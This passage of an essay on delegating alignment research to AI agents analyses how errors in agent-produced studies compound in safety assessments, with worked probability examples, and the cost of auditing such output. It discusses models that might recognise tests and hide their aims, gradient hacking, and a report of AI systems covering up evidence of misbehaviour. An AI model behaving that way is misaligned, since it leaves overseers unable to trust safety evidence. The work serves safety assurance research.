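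The concern about volume has better support. Agents can produce research faster than people can check it, and hurried reviewers will probably catch fewer mistakes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by re-running them. Even for ordinary conferences, *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) calls checking code against papers "a long shot", because it would take so much reviewer time and computing power. But the same paper predicts that AI tools will soon provide reliable reports on mismatches between code and papers, which would greatly reduce reviewers' work.

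The last premise concerns what happens after an error gets through. In most sciences, later work exposes it. The Michelson-Morley experiments and Einstein's special relativity eventually led physicists to give up the luminiferous aether. Bowkis and colleagues note that such correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, people might discover that a safety assessment was too optimistic only after deploying a misaligned system, when it could be too late to correct the mistake.

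Audits of papers can't test this premise, because it depends on how much harm a misaligned system could do before people stopped it. The premise also applies only to some errors, mainly those in results that directly support a decision to deploy a much more capable system. If a study is wrong about why a small model flatters its users, someone will probably correct the error before it does much harm.

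### Right results for the wrong reasons

Two 2026 studies of AI agents in the natural sciences show why it is risky to rely only on a good outcome test for a method that has to work in untested conditions. Even if the method works on data that the agent has never seen, someone may still need to follow the reasoning behind it.

Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave coding agents a simulation of a light detector in ice. The agents had to find out whether the arrival times of photons could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. One measure that works is

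early share = photons that arrive within 1 nanosecond of the first ÷ all photons in the event

Muons score higher on this measure, because one short stretch of their track sends a sharp burst of light towards the detector.

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 got no hint about what to measure. Three of them computed something that looks similar, the share of photons in the first 20% to 25% of each event's own duration. At a distance of 10 metres this separated the particles well, with averages of 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents wrongly explained this by saying that electrons produce a sharper initial burst. Muons do, with a share of 0.37 within the first nanosecond, compared with 0.17 for electrons.

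The agents' measure worked for a different reason. At 10 metres, a typical electron event contained about eight times as many photons as a muon event. With so many photons, a few are likely to arrive very late, which lengthens the event so that most of its light falls in the first quarter of its duration. At 25 metres, the detector picked up only about four photons per event from either particle, and both particles averaged 0.51 on the measure. More data from 10 metres would have kept confirming the result, so the mistake showed up only when the distance changed.

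Eulig found results that looked right but had wrong explanations in four of 20 runs with Opus 4.6 and three of eight with two Gemini 2.5 models. One person classified these runs, and all of them came from the same simulation, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

Eulig proposes a check that takes little effort. An auditor works out what the agent's explanation predicts in a condition the agent didn't use as evidence, then sees whether the prediction holds. This exposed four of the seven cases. The other three required a comparison with a measure already known to be sound, which a researcher working on a new problem wouldn't have. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven is weak evidence of how many new cases they would catch, and a wrong explanation can still pass.

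Conditions change in this way whenever developers apply an alignment method to a more capable model. Researchers can partly test how a method handles the change, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner did by trying their agents' methods on larger models. But the most important case is a model that might recognise the test or hide its aims, and there is no known right answer to check the results against in that case. Some of the confidence in the method then has to come from understanding why it works.

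Chen, Wen and Kirchner also give an example in which good benchmark scores left open how well methods would do in an audit. They required two agents to use unusual methods, one agent working on power seeking and the other on sycophancy. On the benchmarks the agents were optimising, the unusual methods did at least as well as the ordinary ones. In the Petri audits, the unusual method for power seeking did much better than the ordinary ones, but the one for sycophancy did worse.

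Eulig examined the explanations in agents' final reports, while Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined agents' reasoning as they worked. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions in a solution. For a sample of runs, an AI annotator marked where the agent stated a hypothesis, gathered evidence, ran a test or changed its mind. Human experts who checked 25 of these annotated runs agreed with the annotator 95.7% of the time.

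In 68% of the records, the agent gathered evidence and then ignored it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and it revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%. Changing the software around the model made little difference to performance, so better instructions may not solve the problem. In Eulig's results, a prescribed five-step procedure eliminated wrong explanations with Opus 4.6, but both Gemini models gave a wrong explanation when they followed it.

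Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that evaluations based on outcomes can't detect such failures. That conclusion seems too strong. Agents ignored evidence most often in routine workflow tasks (82% of records), where they also performed best, and less often in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%). So some of the ignored evidence presumably didn't matter.

Repeated outcome tests did show that the agents were unreliable. In two of the areas requiring hypothesis testing, an agent's chance of succeeding every time fell below 5% within four to six attempts. Someone who saw only one successful run wouldn't have known this. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind the current frontier, so the percentages are probably out of date.

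### Is it easier to check research than to do it?

There is also a good case that people can oversee AI research they couldn't have done themselves. Leike (2022) says in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that "evaluation is easier than generation", including in alignment research. He makes the same claim about academic research in general in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. A reviewer doesn't need to come up with the idea or try all the approaches that failed.

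The weak-to-strong trial supports this, since Wen and colleagues found the agents' ideas much quicker to check than to devise. But people had already decided what to measure, which left the agents mostly the part of the job that is easiest to check.

In *Note on something from the superalignment section*, Scher objects that evaluation could be somewhat easier than generation, but not by enough to change what people can automate. Scher expects that people can tell bad research from the rest, but doubts that this is enough. The probe study suggests where evaluation stops being easier. An engineer might need an hour to check that the code reads the activations at the right moment, but people might need a research project larger than the original one to find out whether lies will look the same inside the next model.

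But if people can't judge alignment research at all, they couldn't recognise a correct human proposal either, so AI isn't the main problem. The case against delegation therefore has to show that AI makes more errors than human researchers, or errors that are harder to find.

The audits have no human baseline, so they can't show whether AI scientists make more errors than human researchers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite statcheck, a tool that recalculated about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers. About half of these human-written papers contained at least one p-value that didn't match the reported test statistic. This check is much narrower than comparing a paper with its code, so the figure isn't comparable with the error rates of AI scientists. But it would be unreasonable to judge AI scientists as if human researchers never made mistakes.

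The methods of an artifact audit apply directly to empirical alignment work. Human researchers usually publish only what worked, but Wen and colleagues point out that agents record every failed attempt by default. Post-hoc selection should therefore be easier to detect in agents' work than in human research, as long as the auditor gets all the logs.

The detection rates may not carry over so well. In another of Dong's experiments, an AI auditor read the same scientific programs under two descriptions of the task. Each program carried out one step of a larger research problem. When the description opened with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 88% of the faulty programs and 69% of the correct ones over eight readings. When it named only the step the program was supposed to carry out, the rates were 73% and 36%. The change of wording nearly halved the false positive rate, so we can't assume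 that a rate measured on image classifiers will hold for probes.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Some mathematical research can be checked without trusting the author. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes each step in a formal language, and a small program checks that it follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check is the same whether the author is a careful mathematician, a careless agent or a scheming one. Bowkis and colleagues note that models write compelling but false proofs, but a false proof won't pass this check. A proof assistant would have rejected the step containing the sign error in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts.

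People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, because a very long proof can establish a short statement. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is especially optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate with formal methods and experimental feedback.

For much of alignment, though, the difficult part is stating what to prove. Nobody knows how to write "this model is not scheming" as a precise claim about billions of numerical weights. Researchers could prove something narrower, for instance that one component's output always stays below a certain limit. Someone would then have to judge, without help from the proof assistant, how much this matters for safety.

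Dong found a small version of this problem in ordinary code. Auditors from three model families all missed the same 57 faulty programs. Two AI raters later judged that for 44 of these, the specification didn't define what the program should do in the cases where it failed the hidden tests, so an auditor could at best have guessed.

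## How do errors add up when many studies support one safety decision?

A developer deciding whether the next AI system is safe will have many studies to weigh. Even if an auditor checks each one and correctly finds nothing wrong, the decision could still be badly mistaken, because the studies might all depend on the same false assumption. Bowkis and colleagues call this an aggregation-level failure. Audits of AI scientists examine papers one at a time, so they provide no evidence about this kind of failure.

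The failure would happen in the overall safety assessment of Agent N+1. This assessment could be a safety case (a structured argument linking a safety claim to evidence), a risk report, or just one person's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues expect early assessments to rest on many experiments in which the model behaves well, plus some evidence about its internals. They mention that developers might even combine the evidence implicitly, by surveying their research staff. Whatever the form, someone has to turn many uncertain results into one probability that the agent isn't scheming.

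### Ten passes and one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent isn't scheming but all assume the same theory of AI behaviour. They give no numbers for this example, so the ones below are only illustrative.

Suppose a safe model passes each of ten studies with probability 0.9, and an unsafe model passes each with probability 0.3. One pass multiplies the odds of safety by 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. If the studies are independent, ten passes multiply them by

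3¹⁰ = 59,049

Starting from even odds, the chance that the model is unsafe is now 1 in 59,050, or about 0.002%.

Now suppose all ten studies assume that the model can't tell a test from real use, and there is a 10% chance that this is false. If it is false, an unsafe model behaves well whenever it notices a test, and it passes each study with probability 0.9, just as a safe one does. An unsafe model then has two ways to pass all ten:

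0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.000005 + 0.034868 ≈ 0.0349

A safe model passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.3487. The ten passes therefore multiply the odds of safety by 0.3487 ÷ 0.0349, or about 10, leaving about a 9% chance that the model is unsafe.

The combined estimate can be badly wrong even if every paper allows for the doubtful assumption. In that case, an unsafe model passes a single study with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36, so each paper correctly reports that its result multiplies the odds of safety by 2.5. An auditor should approve all ten papers. Someone who multiplies the ten factors together gets 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,537, and puts the chance of an unsafe model at 0.01%. Multiplying the factors is the only mistake, and it makes the estimate nearly 900 times too low.

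| Studies passed | Factor if independent | Chance unsafe | Factor with the shared assumption | Chance unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 2.5 | 29% |
| 3 | 27 | 3.6% | 7.5 | 12% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.002% | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ | practically zero | 10 | 9% |

With the shared assumption, the factor cannot rise above 10, however many studies the model passes. This is a problem for a plan whose main attraction is that agents can produce a lot of research cheaply. One good test of the assumption would help far more than another ninety studies. If it lowered the doubt from 10% to 1%, the factor would rise to about 100 and the chance of an unsafe model would fall to 1%.

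More passes can even weaken the case for safety. A model that recognises every test might pass all of them, so suppose the pass rate rises to 1 whenever the assumption is false. The factor then reaches 6.4 after four passes, but falls to 4.1 after ten and 2.1 after twenty. It falls because even a safe model should fail about one study in ten when the tests work, so a long perfect record starts to suggest that they don't.

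In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) found a similar effect in a more detailed model of a software safety argument, which combined test results with a formal verification of the program. In one fairly plausible case, adding the verification cut doubt about safety by two-thirds. With other inputs, an entirely favourable verification result lowered confidence. They take no position on whether this would happen when real experts judge real systems.

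Correlation doesn't always make an assessment too optimistic. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) analysed part of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. If the components were independent, 95% confidence in the whole would require about 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. If they tended to hold or fail together, less confidence in each would be enough. The danger of too much optimism is greatest where many studies support the same claim, which is how a large volume of automated research would probably enter an assessment.

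### Where the correlations come from

Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of correlation between errors. First, agents with the same weights, training data and training methods tend to make the same mistakes, and agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. Second, human reviewers share biases. Third, studies share assumptions, methods and concepts, whoever carries them out.

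Some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others won't show up even if someone compares every pair of papers. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records how each one lands and whether they match. Any two of these three facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. Errors in three papers could be related in the same way. The links can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to do gradient hacking, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

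When Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten alignment failures, the agents' proposals showed how strong shared habits can be. Of the methods proposed for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had generated itself. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute this convergence to the dominant literature on each failure. The agents seem to have picked up the habits of human researchers, so a different model that read the same papers might well have converged on the same methods.

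This doesn't show that the results are wrong. Agents can converge on a method because it works, and on two of the failures they switched to preference optimisation once it scored better. Broader exploration also wasn't associated with higher scores. Making the agents less alike might even hurt, because the literature survey and results forum they shared both seem to have helped. In a test on sycophancy, removing the survey lowered the share of the possible improvement that the agents achieved from 29.4% to 20.7%, and removing the forum lowered it from 23.3% to 17.1%, though each figure comes from a single run.

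For a safety assessment, shared measurements are probably a bigger concern than shared methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner audited all ten failures with the same tool, Petri, so a blind spot in its judge model could affect all ten verdicts.

### How much do different models help?

An obvious remedy is to use models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support for this, since it found that models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or base architecture. But it also found that more accurate models make mistakes more similar to each other's, so the remedy may work less well as models improve.

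In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of various quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models. Here, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than the rest. A standard formula gives a sense of what these figures mean. If n estimates have errors of equal size with correlation r, averaging them is about as good as averaging

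n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. By this formula, 50 answers from one model are worth about 1.1 independent answers, and one answer from each of 15 models is worth about 1.6. Extremely large and small quantities inflate the correlations somewhat, but different models clearly help less than their number suggests.

Copies of one model help even less, which is a problem for a method that Barrett and colleagues propose for assigning probabilities in a safety case. They had 50 simulated experts, all GPT-4o-mini in roles such as economist and policy analyst, revise their estimates over several rounds. The panel makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but agreement among its members is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

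Larger models also make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, while those among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and people, because the human figures come from other research and an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

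Having AI auditors vote may not help either. On a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. So if one auditor out of fifteen objects to a safety study, investigating the objection makes more sense than outvoting it.

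A lab could also choose auditors that differ from each other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that estimated differences in how models were made predict how often they fail together. But all these studies use questions with known answers, and models might agree more often or less often when they judge alignment research.

### Drawing a map of the dependencies

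A Bayesian network is a diagram of how uncertain things depend on one another. Each node is one of those things, such as whether an assumption holds, and has arrows to whatever it influences. Each node also has a table giving the probability of each of its outcomes under every combination of its influences. The ten-study calculation is a small Bayesian network, with arrows from "the model is safe" and "the model can't recognise tests" to each of the ten results.

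In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) suggest using such networks when several pieces of evidence for one claim aren't independent of each other. Bowkis and colleagues think the approach may help with alignment too.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a worked example from software testing. Programmers build a system from a specification, and testers use the same specification to decide what counts as a correct result, so an error in it can both cause a fault and hide it. A correct system passes the tests 98.5% of the time and a faulty one 33.1%, so a pass multiplies the odds that the system is correct by about 3. If someone first checks that the specification is suitable for testing, the figures become 99.5% and 13.3%, and the factor rises to 7.5. An assessor can use the network to see that it is worth checking the specification,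 which the rest of the evidence shares.

The probabilities are the weak point of such a network. Bloomfield and Rushby say theirs were "plucked from the air", and they had warned in 2020 that experts can seldom supply all the probabilities a network needs. If a study's result depends on ten yes-or-no assumptions, its table has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, one for each combination of assumptions. They also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway of 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments, five of which used Bayesian networks. All 12 could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a network has to fit the particular argument, and that drawing one takes "a creative act" because the written argument doesn't contain the dependencies. They recommend trying different values to see what matters, which seems a better use of a network than trusting the final figure.

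Bloomfield and Rushby also show how much doubt about independence can lower confidence. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and a separate analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the doubts multiply to 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. If the assessors are only 90% sure of that independence, they multiply 99.5% by 0.9 and get 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone.

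That is too harsh if the second analysis might merely repeat the first. Testing would still give 95%, and weighting the two possibilities gives about 99%. But the harshness is reasonable if a single false assumption would invalidate both. An assessor therefore needs to know how the studies are linked, which is often a hard-to-supervise judgement, and can't account for links that depend on assumptions nobody has noticed.

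### Condensing the research

Mapping dependencies would be easier with fewer studies. An agent could pick the most important papers, but the assessment would then rely on that agent's judgement of what is important.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest an alternative called compactification. Periodically, an agent would produce a few new pieces of research meant to capture the findings of the existing work. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the original studies' conclusions. More accurate predictions would indicate a better condensed version. Human reviewers could then check a handful of studies thoroughly.

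This is still only an idea for future research, and the scoring rewards agreement with the original conclusions whether or not they are right. If ten papers share a false assumption, a condensed version that repeats it could predict all ten conclusions. The condensed version might still help if it states the assumption clearly enough for a reviewer to question it.

### Evidence that fails for different reasons

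Developers can also look for evidence that doesn't share the weaknesses of what they already have. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Bloomfield and Rushby, say that new evidence adds most when it would be likely if the claim were true but surprising if it were false, given the earlier evidence. By this standard, the tenth pass in the example adds almost nothing. An unsafe model that has passed nine studies almost certainly recognises tests, so it will pass the tenth as readily as a safe model would.

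Suppose that only five of the ten studies depend on the model not recognising tests. The other five examine its internal activations and depend on a different assumption, which also has a 10% chance of being false. If the two assumptions are unrelated, five passes in either group multiply the odds that the model is safe by about 9.6, and all ten passes multiply them by about 93. The chance that the model is unsafe falls from 9% to about 1%.

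Real assumptions are rarely so separate. Testing and formal verification look like very different kinds of evidence, but in the argument that Littlewood and Wright analysed, a mistake in the specification could undermine both. In alignment, researchers might develop their behavioural tests and probes on the same model organisms. If those models misbehave in unrealistic ways, both kinds of evidence will mislead.

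Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest that a separate team could build the case against the system. That team needs only one strong objection, so it has good reason to look for an assumption that all the supporting studies share. Agents could probably do much of this work cheaply, but copies of the agent that wrote the studies may make the same assumptions.

### Why debate doesn't yet solve the problem

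In AI debate, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, and a human judge decides. The systems can split the answer into smaller claims, and split those again, until they reach a disagreement that the judge can settle. This works well if the answer follows from the smaller claims by deduction, because a single false step then defeats the argument and the judge has to examine only that step.

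A safety assessment doesn't split neatly into smaller questions, because the answers are probabilities and the right way to combine them depends on how they are related. Ten debates could each correctly conclude that one study multiplies the odds of safety by 2.5. Multiplying those ten factors together would still give a 0.01% chance that the model is unsafe, when the true figure is 9%.

Some of the smaller questions would also remain hard, such as how much we can learn about Agent N+1 from an experiment on a model organism. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods assume one person can answer each question clearly and correctly. Splitting up a problem still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often they are in alignment research.

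Some newer forms of debate do use probabilities. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one AI splits a claim into subclaims, a second assigns each a probability, and the first chooses which to dispute. This is meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, in which a debater splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that its opponent can't find the flaw, even if it knows there is one.

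However, the second AI can defeat a sound argument by giving many subclaims low probabilities. The method therefore works only for problems that are stable enough, roughly meaning that small changes in the parts don't change the conclusion much. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler method with stronger guarantees, but only for the same class of problems. It also proves that this method is in a certain sense the best possible without further assumptions about the human judgements.

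The debate in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) comes closer to handling correlation. The debaters argue about a computation that involves chance, and at each step one of them states the probability of the next outcome given everything so far. These probabilities can represent any correlation, because the probability for the tenth study can depend on the results of the first nine. But the debaters need an agreed computation, which for a safety assessment would have to be something like a Bayesian network that already includes the shared assumptions.

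The guarantee also covers only computations whose result doesn't change too sharply when the judge's answers change slightly. The ten-study calculation seems to meet that condition, but meeting it isn't very reassuring. A judge who puts the chance that the shared assumption is wrong at 1%, when it should be 10%, will conclude that the model has a 1% chance of being unsafe rather than 9%. The final error is slightly smaller than the judge's, but it could easily change the decision to deploy.

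## How much auditing would delegation require?

Studies can't be combined into a safety assessment until someone has checked which of them are sound, and agents produce research too fast for people to do this by hand. Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten alignment failures. The agents produced about 1,600 training methods, and a lab that ran all ten searches in parallel would have them within two days. A lab that delegates research on this scale has to decide which outputs to check, how thoroughly to check them, and how far to trust an AI that does the checking.

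### What has to be in place first

Once the research is over, nobody can reconstruct most of what an auditor needs. Before the agents start, a lab has to arrange for:

- complete logs of every run, including failed and abandoned ones
- code that someone else can run, along with its data and model weights
- a statement of each method, fixed before the agent sees any results
- test data that the agents can't reach
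- enough computing power to repeat the experiments

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the logs and code behind AI-generated papers, and to audit them actively. A company can easily impose the same rule on its own agents, but a complete log may have to span several sessions. In the alignment searches, the agent began each new method in a fresh session and used a memory file to carry over what it had learned. An auditor who read only the last session wouldn't know which earlier scores had influenced the method. The logs also need protection. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record their activity as security-critical infrastructure.

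Having the code isn't enough if it doesn't run, as Yue and colleagues found with half of the papers whose code they tried.

The frozen method descriptions in the alignment searches had to include every detail needed to reproduce the run, such as the training objective or how the agent built its data. An auditor can compare these descriptions with the code. But an agent can still select post hoc by writing 150 accurate descriptions in advance and reporting only the method that scored best, so the auditor also needs the other 149.

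Once someone uses a score on hidden test data to choose between methods, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner did, that score is no longer an independent test of the chosen method. A lab that made such choices every week would regularly need new hidden test data.

Re-running experiments on small models takes little compute. Training with each method in the alignment searches took about half an hour on one GPU, so repeating all 1,600 would take 800 GPU-hours, or just over four days on a machine with eight GPUs. Using three random seeds per method would take nearly two weeks. But nobody is going to retrain a frontier model for an audit, so checking claims about how a particular frontier model came to behave as it does depends much more on the logs.

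### Checking 1,600 outputs

Suppose agents hand in 1,600 outputs, 20% of them flawed, and an AI auditor reads the logs and code behind each one. With that access, the auditor that Luo and colleagues tested flagged 78.3% of flawed cases and 30.0% of sound ones. At those rates:

flaws caught = 320 × 0.783 ≈ 251

flaws missed = 320 − 251 = 69

false alarms = 1,280 × 0.300 = 384

The auditor flags 635 outputs, and experts have to examine all of them to find the 251 with real flaws. The other 965 outputs pass, but about one in fourteen of those is also flawed.

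The 20% flaw rate is an assumption. It is close to the share of mismatched results in *FABSCORE*, but that audit counted individual numbers, and one output can contain dozens. The share of papers with at least one mismatch varied widely between systems, so the table covers different flaw rates as well as different auditors.

| Outputs with flaws | Auditor's true / false positive rate | Flaws caught | Flaws missed | False alarms | Outputs for experts to examine | Flawed share of what passes |
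|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78.3% / 30.0% | 25 | 7 | 470 | 495 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 78.3% / 30.0% | 251 | 69 | 384 | 635 | 7.2% |
| 50% | 78.3% / 30.0% | 626 | 174 | 240 | 866 | 24% |
| 20% | 47.0% / 44.3% (paper alone) | 150 | 170 | 567 | 717 | 19% |
| 20% | 79% / 16% (implied by the updated study) | 253 | 67 | 205 | 458 | 5.9% |
| 20% | 95% / 5% (hypothetical) | 304 | 16 | 64 | 368 | 1.3% |

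Better research saves the experts less work than one might hope. If the share of flawed outputs falls from 20% to 2%, experts still have to examine 495 outputs, almost all of them flagged by mistake. At that point, lowering the false positive rate would save more work than any further improvement in the research.

These figures are probably too optimistic, because the auditor knew which flaw to look for. If it had to run all four checks on every output, it would raise about 980 false alarms on the 1,280 sound outputs, again assuming the checks' errors are independent.

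The example also assumes that the experts are always right. If they recognise only nine in ten of the real flaws among the flagged outputs, 94 flawed outputs get through instead of 69. For some questions they could do much worse. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept about a quarter of them. Experts will agree more often about whether code matches a paper than about whether to accept a paper, but judging what a result implies about the next AI system is at least as hard as judging a conference paper.

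### Checking costs more than producing

Chen, Wen and Kirchner estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in API fees, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. Each search scored roughly 150 methods, so each method cost a little over $6, not counting the GPUs that trained the models. At that rate, all 1,600 outputs would cost about $10,000.

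Suppose experts are paid $150 an hour and work as fast as the students in the reviewing trial by Yue and colleagues. Checking the 635 flagged outputs without help, at 95.6 minutes each, would take 1,012 hours and cost about $152,000. With reports from the AI tool, at 24.8 minutes each, it would take 262 hours and cost about $39,000, which is still four times the cost of producing the research. For checking to cost no more than production, experts would have to check each flagged output in about six and a half minutes.

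The gap between the cost of producing research and the cost of auditing it is smaller for open-ended research, but only because production is more expensive. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, each main agent used less than $1,500 in API credit, plus some GPU time. Each review took an expert days, which is why the study covered only two papers. At $150 an hour, a review lasting two eight-hour days would cost $2,400. If each of the 635 flagged outputs needed a review of that length, the work would take five people a year.

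Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a similar imbalance across the sciences. Agents have made it easy to generate hypotheses and candidate solutions, but testing them is still slow and expensive, partly because cells take time to grow and chemical reactions take time to finish. Mathematics and computer science are partial exceptions, because a computer can do much of the checking. Even there, Thang Luong, who led the work on a proof-writing agent at the company, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than people can review them. Alignment experiments also run on computers, so agents can repeat them easily, but it is still hard to judge whether the results apply to the system that developers want to deploy.

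Since new research is so cheap, a lab could skip the experts and discard everything the auditor flags. The agents would have to produce about 2,650 outputs for 1,600 to pass, which would add roughly $7,000 in API fees. About 115 of the 1,600 would still have flaws that the auditor missed. Discarding could also bias the evidence. If the auditor is more suspicious of surprising results, the lab would be more likely to discard a study showing that a trusted safety method fails than one showing that it works.

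### Sampling works for routine research

A lab can also check a random sample of outputs. If 1% of all outputs were seriously flawed, the chance that n randomly chosen ones would all be sound would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. So if about 300 outputs all pass a check that catches every serious flaw, the lab can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are seriously flawed.

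An imperfect check requires a larger sample. If p is the flaw rate to rule out and d is the share of flaws that the check catches, n has to be large enough that

(1 − p × d)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Sample, perfect check | Sample, check that catches 78.3% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% flawed | 59 | 76 |
| Fewer than 1% flawed | 299 | 382 |
| Fewer than 0.1% flawed | 2,995 | 3,825 |

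These numbers are calculated for a very large stock of outputs. With only 1,600 outputs, the sample needed to support the 1% claim with a perfect check falls to about 270, because it covers a good part of the total. False alarms also add work. Even if all 382 outputs in the larger sample were sound, an auditor with a 30% false positive rate would flag about 115 of them, and experts would have to check and clear each one.

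On current evidence, a lab would probably fail this test. If 20% of outputs were flawed, a sample of 300 would contain about 60 flawed ones. The test would still be worth running, because the lab could replace the assumed 20% with an estimate of its own error rate, accurate to within about 4.5 percentage points.

The formula also assumes that the check is equally likely to catch every flaw. If it never catches conclusions that go beyond the evidence, for example, a sample of any size could pass even if half the outputs had that problem.

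Sampling suits routine work, such as hundreds of small experiments that help a team decide what to try next. A few wrong results there do limited harm, and later experiments will probably expose them. But sampling is a poor way to check the few results that a safety decision depends on. If the decision depends on five of the 1,600 outputs, a random sample of 300 has a 35% chance of including none of them and about a one in 4,400 chance of including all five. Even if the whole sample passes, up to 15 outputs could be flawed without contradicting the 1% claim, and the decision could depend on one of them.

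Someone therefore has to audit all five in full, with new random seeds, new test data and an expert to check whether the conclusion follows. The first difficulty is finding them. An assessor can remove one result at a time and see whether the safety estimate changes much. This method will identify a single decisive experiment, but it can miss an assumption that many results share, because removing any one result leaves the assumption in place.

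### How much can AI auditors do?

If an auditing agent costs the same $4 an hour as a research agent, auditing each of the 1,600 outputs for an hour would cost $6,400, as much as 43 hours of a researcher's time. The real cost is probably higher, because a research agent spends much of its time waiting for training runs to finish and an auditor doesn't. Yue and colleagues allowed their tool up to an hour and 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) per paper.

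Better design can make an AI auditor more useful without making it better at spotting flaws. The auditor in the 1,600-output example must answer yes or no, but Yue and colleagues' tool can also leave a claim unverified. Across their 300 papers, it caught 76.4% of the flawed or questionable claims and wrongly marked 6.8% as supported. It presumably left most of the remaining 17% unverified. Given the same instructions, Codex caught 70.6% and wrongly marked 15.3% as supported. An expert can check an unverified claim but has little reason to recheck one marked as supported.

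However, an AI auditor may overlook the same things as the AI that wrote the research, especially if both run on the same model, as the agents and the code monitor did in the alignment searches.

Suppose a lab adds a second auditor with the same error rates, and experts examine everything that either auditor flags. Both auditors miss only 15 of the 320 flaws if they make their mistakes independently, but still miss 69 if the second is effectively a copy of the first. Real pairs will fall in between. Independent auditors would also give the experts more outputs to examine, 958 in total, of which about 653 would be false alarms.

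### Testing the auditor with planted errors

All of these calculations need the auditor's true and false positive rates, which a lab can measure by planting errors, as Luo and colleagues did. Experts first check a set of projects thoroughly. Someone then inserts an error into some of them and changes the logs and manuscript to match, so the auditor can't find the error just by spotting an inconsistency. The auditor receives the altered and unaltered projects in random order and doesn't know how many contain errors.

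Small tests measure an auditor's accuracy only roughly. If an auditor catches 78 of 100 planted errors, its true positive rate could plausibly be from 69% to 85%. If only 20 of the planted errors are data leaks and it catches 16 of them, the range for leaks is 58% to 92%. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of a given type of error, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. A lab would need a separate set of planted errors for each type, and new sets whenever it changed the auditor or the agents.

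The main weakness of this method is that people can only plant errors they can think of. A lab could also keep every real error that turns up later and test whether the auditor would have caught it in the original work. This set would grow slowly and still omit errors that nobody finds.

Comparing two auditors' findings gives another estimate of how many errors they missed. Suppose one finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 40 are the same. The second auditor has found 40 of the first one's 60, or two thirds. If that is its success rate on all errors, the 50 errors it found imply a total of 75. Together the two have found 70, so about five remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The estimate would still be 75 if the project also contained 100 errors that neither auditor could detect. Auditors that tend to miss the same errors will make the research look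 more thoroughly checked than it is.

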